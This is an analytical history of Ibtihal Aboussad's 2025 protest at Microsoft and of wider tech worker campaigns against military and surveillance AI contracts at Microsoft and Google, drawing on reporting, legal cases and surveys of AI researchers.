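# Ibtihal Aboussad's protest and the history of tech worker dissent over military AI

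## Aboussad's protest and the campaigns at Microsoft before and after it

Ibtihal Aboussad is a Moroccan software engineer who interrupted Microsoft's 50th anniversary event on 4 April 2025 to protest the company's sales of cloud and AI services to the Israeli military. Microsoft dismissed her three days later. She belonged to No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by current and former Microsoft employees to end all the company's contracts with the Israeli military and government. Azure is the service through which Microsoft rents out storage, computing power and AI tools.

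Tech workers had objected to military and immigration contracts for years before Aboussad's protest. Microsoft employees wrote letters in 2018 and 2019 opposing contracts with the US immigration agency and the US Army. Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to drone footage, and later against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel. People still disagree about what these protests achieved and whether employees should have any say in how armed forces use AI.

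### The protest of 4 April 2025

Aboussad, then 25, had spent about three and a half years in Microsoft's AI division, working on software that turns speech into text. In an interview with The Real News Network, she said Microsoft had presented this to her as technology for people with disabilities. Her view of it changed in February 2025, when an Associated Press (AP) investigation described the Israeli military transcribing and translating Palestinians' calls and messages, and she recognised the kind of tool her division made. She contacted the campaign that month and told the organisers she was willing to escalate.

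Middle East Eye's *Inside the campaign to end Microsoft's collaboration with the Israeli army* reports that Aboussad and other employees had already written to management, sought a meeting with the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and sent questions to internal "Ask me anything" forums, all without success. Since she joined only in February, her colleagues presumably did most of this.

The event took place at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, was presenting new products on a livestream when Aboussad walked towards the stage. She shouted that "Microsoft sells AI weapons to the Israeli military" and that the company "powers this genocide in our region". Suleyman paused and answered, "Thank you for your protest, I hear you." She told him that he and all of Microsoft had blood on their hands, and threw a keffiyeh, a scarf that symbolizes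 support for Palestinians, onto the stage before security led her out. Later that day a second engineer, Vaniya Agrawal, interrupted a conversation between Nadella and his two predecessors, Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer. The two women had planned the protests with the campaign, which also held a rally outside.

Both then sent mass emails. In Democracy Now!'s *Microsoft Worker Fired for Israel Protest*, Agrawal said there were thousands of recipients. Aboussad also wrote to Suleyman, Nadella and other executives, telling them, "I did not sign up to write code that violates human rights."

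Microsoft dismissed Aboussad on Monday 7 April for "just cause, wilful misconduct, disobedience or wilful neglect of duty". NBC San Diego's *Microsoft terminates jobs of engineers who protested use of AI products* (2025) quotes this wording from documents that CNBC saw. The company treated her email to the executives as an admission that she had acted deliberately, and said she had meant to "gain notoriety and cause maximum disruption". It added that she could have raised her concerns confidentially with her manager or the employee relations department. It is unclear from either side's account whether she had tried to do so.

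The campaign says Microsoft fired both women, but Agrawal's case is less clear. O'Brien (2025) reported for the AP, in *Microsoft workers say they've been fired after 50th anniversary protest*, that Agrawal had already given notice and was due to leave on 11 April. On the Monday of that week, a manager told her the resignation would take effect at once. In TheWrap's *Microsoft Fires 2 Engineers Who Protested Tech Company’s Israeli Military AI Contracts*, a Microsoft spokesperson said that Agrawal had resigned and Aboussad was "let go".

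### What reporters had documented, and what Aboussad alleged

By April 2025, the AP had reported on internal Microsoft data showing that the Israeli military's use of the company's products rose steeply after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza began. *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, a later AP story published by SecurityWeek, summarises the findings. The military used Azure to compile information gathered through mass surveillance, which it transcribed, translated and cross-checked against its own AI systems for choosing airstrike targets. Several Azure subscriptions belonged to Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military, much as the National Security Agency does for the United States.

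The AP's reporting connected Microsoft's tools to the selection of bombing targets, but the phrase "AI weapons" implies more than the AP reported. Microsoft was selling general-purpose storage, transcription and translation, and the targeting systems were Israel's own. Whether this factual difference matters morally is open to argument.

Aboussad's more personal charge, that Suleyman was allowing "my code" to be used for crimes, is a reasonable inference, since she built speech-to-text software and the military was running speech through Microsoft's tools. But this does not show that her own team's work was used in Gaza. Agrawal's claim that 50,000 Palestinians had been "murdered with Microsoft technology" has much weaker support. The AP's figure of more than 50,000 dead, in a story that Fortune carried, covered deaths across Israel's campaigns in Gaza and Lebanon, whatever technology was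 involved.

Microsoft replied in mid-May with a statement (Microsoft, 2025) confirming that it sold Israel's defence ministry software, professional services, Azure storage and AI services "including language translation". It said it had also given the Israeli government limited emergency help after 7 October to find hostages. It added that an internal review and one by an outside firm, based on documents and interviews with dozens of employees, had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza.

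Microsoft said it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on clouds run by other companies. The reviews covered neither, so they ruled out less than Microsoft's headline finding suggested. The campaign asked for the full report, and Hossam Nasr, one of its founders, called the statement a "PR stunt".

### The ICE and HoloLens letters

Microsoft employees had objected to government contracts before, but more politely. In June 2018, while the Trump administration was separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border, a January blog post about Microsoft's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) resurfaced on social media. More than 100 employees signed an open letter asking Nadella to end the ICE contract, which GeekWire (2018), citing Bloomberg, put at over $19 million.

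Nadella answered the same day, calling the separations "abhorrent" and saying Microsoft had no part in them because ICE was using its cloud for mail, calendars, messaging and document management. *CEO Satya Nadella Says He's Against Family Separation* (Bach, 2018) reported that he kept the contract. He did not change his position after employees confronted him in July at a gathering for interns, where they presented a petition of more than 300,000 names, about 500 of them from Microsoft staff, according to Jezebel's *Microsoft Workers Reportedly Confront CEO With Petition Demanding Termination of ICE Contract*.

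ICE's data on Microsoft's servers grew from 400 terabytes in July 2025 to almost 1,400 in January 2026, according to leaked files obtained by The Guardian and its partners (Windows Central, 2026). The files do not show what kind of data it is. Microsoft told Reuters that it did not believe ICE was using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians (Singh, 2026).

The second letter, in February 2019, concerned HoloLens, Microsoft's augmented reality headset, which lays digital images over what the wearer sees. The US Army had awarded Microsoft $479 million to develop a version for soldiers, under a contract that included the phrase "increased lethality". The signers asked Microsoft to cancel the contract, writing that they "did not sign up to develop weapons" and wanted "a say in how our work is used" (BuzzFeed News, *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract*).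 Aboussad used nearly the same words six years later. According to Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’*, the organisers counted over 250 signatures, a small number for a company of Microsoft's size.

Nadella rejected this demand on principle. He told CNN (2019) that Microsoft was "not going to withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies", though he promised to keep talking with employees. The company kept the contract. In February 2025, six years after the letter, Microsoft and the defence company Anduril announced that Anduril would take over the headset programme.

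Neither letter won a concession, meaning a change in a contract, service or policy that gives protesters at least part of what they wanted. Microsoft had already refused both requests when employees turned against its Israeli contracts.

### The Azure campaign, from a vigil to a partial cut-off

Nasr and colleagues started No Azure for Apartheid in late 2023. In October 2024 Microsoft fired him and another employee, Abdo Mohamed, after they held an unauthorised lunchtime vigil at headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. In February 2025 security removed five employees from a meeting with Nadella. They were wearing shirts that together spelt out "Does Our Code Kill Kids, Satya?" The anniversary protest followed in April.

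From then on the campaign relied mainly on interrupting events and occupying workplaces. In May an engineer named Joe Lopez interrupted Nadella's keynote at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference. Protesters interrupted at least three executives' talks that week, and Microsoft briefly cut the sound on one livestream, Fortune (2025) reported. The campaign says Lopez received a termination letter that he could not open. Employees then found that internal emails containing words such as "Palestine", "Gaza" and "genocide" were not getting through. Microsoft confirmed that it had taken steps to reduce "politically focused emails", according to Fortune (2025).

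Shareholders also put pressure on Microsoft. In July, 60 investors who together held $80 million of its stock asked the company to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI.

On 6 August The Guardian published a joint investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. The reporters interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and obtained leaked company documents. They found that Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate, customised area of Azure. The idea went back to a meeting in late 2021 between Nadella and the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. Before that, the unit had room on its own servers for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. It now aimed to store "a million calls an hour".

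+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data sat on servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, though the reporters could not tell how much of it was Unit 8200's. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several insisted that it had also saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity.

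On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review, this time by the law firm Covington & Burling. Days later, current and former employees and their supporters set up an encampment at the Redmond headquarters, and protesters then held a sit-in in the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Police made arrests. Microsoft fired two of the protesters, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* (2025), while Smith stressed that an investigation was already under way.

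On 25 September, Smith told staff in a memo, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry that he did not name. The Guardian's reporters, Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, identified it as Unit 8200 and called this the first known case of a US technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war began. Smith also told employees that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers, which was quite different from what Nadella had said in 2019.

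Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* has five steps in it:

- stronger human rights checks before the company signs national security contracts
- closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments
- periodic reviews of its acceptable-use policies as circumstances change
- more guidance for staff on what those policies mean in practice
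- new ways for employees to raise concerns

The last of these, a channel called Trusted Technology Review, had already been running since autumn 2025. Employees can use it to report a suspected breach of policy, anonymously if they wish. Had it existed in April 2025, it would have given Aboussad another internal route. The HoloLens signers had asked for a say in which contracts the company signs, and the channel does not give employees that.

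### How far protest caused the cut-off

Aboussad told The Real News Network that Microsoft acted after the August protests, and that this "did show that escalation works". But Microsoft announced the second review nine days after The Guardian's article and before the encampment began, so the encampment cannot have prompted it. The encampment may have made the lawyers work faster, or made it harder for them to clear Microsoft a second time, but there is no public evidence either way.

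Smith thanked The Guardian in his memo and explained that its sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Davies and Abraham wrote that the decision came directly from their investigation. They are not neutral on the point, but the Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, came to the same conclusion in June 2026. Its *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) attributed Microsoft's actions to outside journalism and the legal review that followed, and expressly not to staff criticism or whistle-blowing.

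The first review is the best evidence for that view. By May 2025 the campaign had been running for about a year and a half, several people had lost their jobs over it, and millions had seen video of the April protest, yet the review found no violation. The second review found one by examining Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, without opening the customer's files. Much of that material must have existed in May, but by August the investigators had a precise allegation, with a unit, a data centre and a type of recording to look for. IHRB offers a further explanation, that the staff in Israel who knew most about the project were the least forthcoming in the first review.

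Still, IHRB separates journalism from dissent too sharply. The Guardian's story rested partly on leaked internal Microsoft documents and on sources inside the company. It is not publicly known whether the sources or whoever leaked the documents had links to the campaign. Smith also had an obvious reason to thank a newspaper rather than the people who had occupied his office, since crediting them would have invited more such protests.

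Microsoft did quietly acknowledge its employees' concerns. It presented the May 2025 review as a response to concerns from "our employees and the public" about media reports, and in June 2026 it again listed employees, along with shareholders and members of the public, among those who had raised the issue. Most likely, protest helped prompt Microsoft to investigate and kept people inside the company discussing the issue, while the reporting determined what the investigators found. Fear of legal consequences probably mattered too, since the recordings were on European servers and IHRB says the exposure to EU law alarmed Microsoft.

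### What Microsoft did not concede

Microsoft disabled only some services to one unit, and the Israeli military remained a customer for the rest. Smith told staff that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Nasr called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but pointed out that the vast majority of the contract was intact. Microsoft would not answer when the AP asked how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

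The surveillance itself was probably not disrupted much. According to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive, as much as 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls, out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, well before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented, and Microsoft said only, in its June 2026 summary, that the ministry "apparently planned" a move to a competitor. If the transfer went through, the contested work continued with another supplier.

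Berger (2025) notes in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data in advance and that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the armed forces. The officials would probably have said this even if it were untrue, but the unit did have seven weeks to prepare between the article and the cut-off. Berger adds that if such cut-offs became common, security agencies might avoid relying on private companies, especially foreign ones.

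The campaign has also continued and widened. In February 2026, as Microsoft began requiring staff around Seattle to work in the office three days a week, its members picketed the Redmond campus and handed out flyers. They now also want Microsoft to drop its contracts with ICE, which employees first asked Nadella to do in 2018. In August 2026, a year after the encampment, organisers were still calling on Microsoft to cut ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

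## Google: Project Maven, Project Nimbus and the 2026 Pentagon contract

### Project Maven and the 2018 letter

In June 2018, while Microsoft was rejecting its employees' demands over ICE, Google gave in to its own staff over Project Maven. The Pentagon had started the programme in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google won a contract that September. According to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018), Google was to supply computer vision software that detects and identifies objects in the footage, freeing analysts for other tasks.

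Google held the contract through another company, ECS Federal, an arrangement The Intercept described as an attempt to conceal it. Most employees learned of the work in March 2018, when Gizmodo and The Intercept made it public. Google replied that the software flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only" (quoted in Gray, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, 2018). The claim of non-offensive use is hard to accept because the Pentagon wanted the analysis partly to improve bombing strikes against Islamic State.

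Employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that the company cancel Project Maven immediately and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). They also warned that Maven would damage Google's brand and make it harder to hire. Over 3,000 people had signed the letter when The New York Times reported on it in April, and the total later reached about 4,000. Around a dozen employees resigned.

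On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Six days later Pichai published AI Principles in which Google promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other ways.

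The signers got much of what they wanted, but neither demand in full. Google worked on Maven for another nine months, and it banned weapons, which is narrower than the ban on warfare technology they had requested. Still, the concession was probably expensive. The Intercept found that executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract while the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, citing the new principles and gaps in its government certifications.

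The Maven protest was separate from the Google walkout, though people often confuse the two. About 20,000 employees walked out in November 2018 over Google's handling of sexual harassment, after The New York Times reported that the company had given a $90 million exit package to an executive accused of misconduct. Google had announced its departure from Maven five months earlier, a decision employees brought about by writing a letter and, in some cases, resigning.

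Maven continued without Google. Palantir, which makes data analysis software for armed forces and intelligence agencies, became the project's best-known contractor. In May 2024 it won a deal worth up to $480 million for a later version of the system.

### Project Nimbus and the sit-ins of April 2024

In April 2021 Israel's finance ministry announced that Google and Amazon had won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to public bodies. That October, employees of both companies published a letter in The Guardian condemning the deal. They left their names off because they feared retaliation. Both companies kept the contract, and the employees' protest grew into No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign that employees run with outside groups.

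The contract restricted Google much more than Maven had. Its terms barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Israeli officials presented this in 2021 as protection against a boycott. If the reports are accurate, Google could not withdraw services from a military unit, as Microsoft did from Unit 8200 in 2025, without breaching its contract. Documents leaked in October 2025 also described a secret code the companies would use to warn Israel if law enforcement in another country ordered them to hand over its data.

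Google says Nimbus is not directed at sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence. But training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli government departments, including the defence ministry, could use Google's full set of cloud AI tools, such as face detection and object tracking. In February 2024 the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate said that "phenomenal things" were happening in battle because of Nimbus. He declined to say what they were, so the remark is hard to assess.

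In March 2024 Google fired an engineer who had shouted at a company event that he refused to build technology that "empowers genocide". On 16 April dozens of employees staged sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. In Sunnyvale they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, and livestreamed the protest. Police arrested nine people. Google initially fired 28 employees, and the total rose to about 50 over the following days.

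The campaign said some of those dismissed had not directly taken part in the sit-ins. Google denied this, and no independent finding supports either account. In June more than 1,100 students and young workers pledged not to take jobs at Google or Amazon until the companies left Nimbus.

### What US labour law protects

At the end of April 2024 the dismissed workers filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces employees' right to organise. They argued that Google had punished them for a peaceful protest connected to their working conditions. The current status of the charge is unclear.

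They had to make that connection because US law gives little protection to protests about a product. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees, with or without a union, who act together "for the purpose of collective bargaining or other mutual aid or protection". In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the Supreme Court held that "mutual aid or protection" can include political causes beyond the workplace, such as the minimum wage. But it added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests as employees to be protected.

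US labour law usually does not protect employees who protest about what their company sells or who it sells to. In the 1953 case *Jefferson Standard*, the Supreme Court let a broadcaster dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Employees have a better case if they object to doing weapons work themselves, particularly if the company hired them for something else.

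Legal protection for a protest also depends on its form. Since *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), employers have been able to dismiss workers who occupy company property, although the National Labor Relations Board has protected some short, peaceful stoppages inside workplaces. A letter is therefore legally safer than a sit-in, but even a letter may be unprotected if it is only about the customer. Aboussad would probably have had a weak case, both because she interrupted a company event and because she was objecting to a sale.

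### The end of the weapons pledge and the Pentagon contract

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles, withdrawing the main promise it had made after Maven. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-authored a post announcing the change. Google would now consider whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Hassabis argued that companies had to work with governments if democratic values were to prevail.

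He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner (2026), in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, replies that Hassabis had announced the changes himself. Alex Turner, who was then a research scientist at DeepMind, is right about this, because a promise to weigh each case does not restrict a company in advance, unlike a list of things it will not do.

In late April 2026, news broke that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its family of AI models, on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), the contract states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts said the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect this. Google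 also has to change its own safety filters if they block a lawful use that the government wants.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, judged these terms more permissive than OpenAI's, though he cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract. On 1 May the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

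Google still turns down some military work. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner credits an internal ethics review with stopping the company's bid for a drone contract. He argues that such reviews will do little under the new agreement, because the Pentagon will not tell Google when it uses Gemini to help plan a strike. This seems a serious problem for any company that has replaced fixed limits with case-by-case judgement.

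### Letters, resignations and a union vote

Turner had spent months trying to prevent the deal. He thought Google had learned to withstand petitions and sit-ins and would not much mind losing 100 ordinary engineers, but might mind losing a few people it could not replace. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who in 2018 had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

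About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean. In March 2026 Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, an AI company that the Pentagon had labelled a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Turner also took holiday to write a 25-page proposal with alternative contract terms. Hassabis referred it to senior policy staff, who never answered Turner.

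These efforts may have had some effect. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes a New York Times report from March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven. The brief added to their worries. But Google signed the contract in April, and Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat. He left on 9 June. He believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign, but this can't be checked. Dean left Google that summer, though there is no public evidence that he did so because of the contract.

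Nearly 600 employees signed an open letter to Pichai when news of the likely deal leaked. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, and that many colleagues had not heard of the contract because Google had never clearly told them about it. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military.

Resignations followed, including that of René Mayrhofer, the director responsible for Android platform security, who said in June that the contract had made his departure "unavoidable". He had other grievances, and Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026) quotes his complaint that Google had quietly dropped its goal of becoming carbon-neutral.

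Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London who worked on making power grids more efficient, formally resigned on 20 October. She had stopped working in April, the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using up her sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Her objections had begun with Nimbus. A senior manager refused to let her raise it at a team meeting, and she says that news links she posted in internal channels disappeared if they contained the word "genocide". The BBC spoke to several other DeepMind employees who had recently resigned or were about to, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

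Liguori did win a concession from Google. She had spoken out despite a clause in her employment contract that barred her from disparaging the company for life. Breese reports that a Google executive told UK staff in early November that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. This makes it easier for former employees to speak about military contracts, but it does not change the contracts.

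DeepMind's London staff are also trying to form a union. They launched their bid in May 2026 (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). The Communication Workers Union announced a 98% vote in favour (*Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026), but only its own members at DeepMind voted, so the result does not show what the whole workforce thinks. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News (*Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026).

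At the start of December, staff had not yet voted on whether a union should represent the roughly 1,200 people at the London office. For *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) spoke to organisers who want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Google's lawyers say the union could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours. The unions' request is not much broader, since Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining on pay, hours and holidays. A yes vote would therefore give employees no direct say over military contracts, but management would have to deal with their union.

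Other unions may also find it easier to recruit at Google. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that the company agreed in November to let one of them, Prospect, into its UK offices after a change in the law.

### Why Maven won a concession and Nimbus did not

Maven and Nimbus differed most obviously in their contracts. Google could leave Maven by letting an 18-month agreement expire, but leaving Nimbus would have meant breaking a much larger contract that reportedly forbade it to withdraw. This largely explains why Google did not give in to the sit-ins. It does not explain why Google accepted such terms three years after Maven, nor does it explain the Pentagon deal, which employees opposed before Google had signed anything.

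Google has also made it harder for employees to organise. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. These closures and management's silence about the deal probably help explain why the 2026 letter attracted about a quarter as many signatures as the 2018 letter. More signatures might not have changed the outcome.

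Several current and former employees blame the job market. Tech companies have laid off many people and hope to replace more with AI, so they worry less than they did about threats to resign. This is plausible for 2024 and 2026, but Google also ignored the Nimbus letter in 2021, when companies were hiring rapidly. The explanation also fits DeepMind poorly. According to Steinhorn, its researchers are so hard to replace that it has had no layoffs in years, yet their opposition did not stop the Pentagon contract.

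Google employees still sign petitions. In July 2026, 4,500 of them asked for protection against layoffs, more than four times the number who signed the Pentagon letter (ABC7 San Francisco, *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026). Perhaps insecurity has made employees more concerned about their own jobs, which is also the subject on which US law protects them best.

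Politics seems the strongest explanation for the 2026 contract. Google left Maven in 2018 without formal penalty. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the government told the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's, so a refusal would have left Google exposed to similar treatment while the Pentagon still had plenty of other suppliers.

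Politics may have hurt the Nimbus campaign in a different way, because the Maven signers could appeal to a general unease about war, whereas the Israeli-Palestinian conflict was more likely to divide the workforce. Tactics probably mattered less than it might appear, because the Nimbus campaigners also began with a letter and occupied offices only after Google had conceded nothing for more than two years.

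## What surveys and comparisons of many protests show

The campaigns at Microsoft and Google are well documented, but the records cannot show how many employees agreed with the protesters or whether the best-known protests are typical. The 4,000 names on the Maven letter, for instance, don't show how many of the employees who did not sign also agreed with it. Researchers have tried to answer these questions by surveying people who work on AI and comparing larger numbers of protests.

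### What AI researchers said they would do

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed machine learning researchers in autumn 2019, about a year and a half after the Maven letter. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Four in five respondents worked in academia and about a third in industry, including some who worked in both, so most were not tech company employees.

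Of those asked about Google's decision to leave Maven, 59% supported it, 9% opposed it, and most of the rest were neutral. The question mentioned that some employees had "voiced ethical concerns" but gave no argument for keeping the contract, which may have nudged a few people towards approval.

The survey also covered three kinds of military and intelligence work: logistics software for armed forces, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and fire on targets by themselves once a person has activated them. Each respondent answered questions about two of these. Those who opposed other researchers doing the work then said what they would do if their own organisation took it up.

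Of the 306 people asked about autonomous weapons, 225 opposed the work and answered the follow-up question. Forty per cent of those 225, or about 90 people, said they would join a public protest. That is 29% of everyone asked. The same calculation gives much lower figures for surveillance and logistics:

| Type of work | People asked | Opponents | Opponents who would protest publicly | Share of all asked who would protest | Share of all asked who would resign or threaten to |
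|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 306 | 225 | 40% | 29% | 31% |
| Surveillance | 289 | 115 | 34% | 13% | 11% |
| Logistics | 281 | 40 | 22% | 3% | 2% |

The figures are lower for surveillance and logistics mainly because fewer people objected to those uses. People who opposed surveillance were nearly as ready to protest as people who opposed autonomous weapons. The logistics figure is based on about nine people.

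Surveillance comes closest to what Unit 8200 did with Azure, and about 40% of the researchers were against it and 28% in favour. But the question was about intelligence agencies in the country where they worked, so their answers are a poor guide to their views on sales to Israel. Respondents in industry were somewhat more opposed to surveillance work than those in academia, which suggests that the large number of academics did not inflate the opposition.

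### A survey about working with the Pentagon

Another survey, conducted a few months later by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives quite a different impression. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, asked AI professionals at US companies how they felt about working on a project funded by the Department of Defense. Some 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative, including only 7% who were extremely negative.

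Aiken and colleagues used LinkedIn to sample people with AI skills in the main US technology hubs, whereas the conference researchers came from many countries and mostly worked at universities. Just over half of the CSET respondents had at some point worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts, and these respondents tended to be more positive.

The wording of the questions probably matters at least as much. A project "funded by the Pentagon" could be disaster relief or basic research, and the CSET respondents were more willing to do humanitarian work than battlefield work. Zhang and colleagues asked about a weapon that fires by itself. Someone could welcome Pentagon funding and still refuse to build such a weapon, so the two results don't really conflict.

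The CSET survey has a more serious weakness in its response rate, since only 160 (4%) of the about 4,000 people who received it replied. Aiken and colleagues found that the respondents resembled the wider group in employer size, location and type of work, but warned that their attitudes to the military might still differ. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares these results with a second survey and reports that most tech professionals in both were willing to work on Pentagon projects, which is somewhat reassuring.

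Both surveys were taken before the war in Gaza and before the Pentagon began using large language models on classified networks. They are useful for judging how much support the Maven protesters had, but much less useful for judging support for Aboussad or for the Google employees who opposed the 2026 contract.

### How many people acted

Workers can tell a survey that they would resign without giving anything up. Far fewer have signed letters or left, although only rough calculations are possible.

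Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 80,000 employees at the end of 2017, so the roughly 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter were about 5% of the workforce. By the end of 2024 it had about 183,000 employees, so the roughly 1,000 who signed the Pentagon letter in 2026 were about 0.5%. These headcounts include Alphabet's smaller businesses and leave out contractors, and the later one predates the letter by more than a year. Still, the share of employees who signed fell much more steeply than the number of signatures, because the company more than doubled in size.

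About a dozen people resigned over Maven, which is 0.3% of the number who signed. In the 2019 survey, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons, and 11% over surveillance. These figures are not fully comparable, because Maven was not an autonomous weapon, the survey counted threats as well as resignations, and Google gave in before most signers had to decide whether to leave. Even so, the gap is so large that stated willingness to resign seems to be a poor predictor of actual resignations.

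Some evidence points the other way. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) cites a small UK survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. But the survey figure covers harmful products of every kind, and perhaps a whole career, whereas the Maven figure covers one contract over a few months.

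### Whether the famous cases are typical

Most dissent probably never reaches the public. When Zhang and colleagues asked about autonomous weapons, 55% of respondents said they would avoid working on the project and 51% said they would raise their concerns with a superior, but only 25% said they would speak out publicly under their own names. Someone who quietly moves to another team gives journalists nothing to report, so a history built from news stories will make dissent look rarer and more confrontational than it is.

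In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) searched US newspapers from the 1980s to March 2025 for reports of political or social action by workers at Google and Microsoft. The search returned 11,859 articles, of which 154 were relevant, and these described 153 separate actions. Of those actions, 22 (14%) were anti-war or pro-Palestinian. Another 28% concerned pay, benefits and employment status, and another 16% concerned diversity and discrimination.

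Tactics were mostly undramatic. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests such as petitions each made up 22% of the total, and lawsuits 16%. Aboussad's interruption, two weeks after the count ended, was therefore unusual in both cause and form.

The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. Companies' crackdowns may have worked, or editors may have lost interest, and Abdalla acknowledges that the data cannot show which. An industry-wide count shows a later surge. In *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power*, Anway cites figures from Collective Action in Tech, an organisation that documents such protests, showing one workplace action in 2012 and nearly 70 in 2021. Better record-keeping may explain part of the increase.

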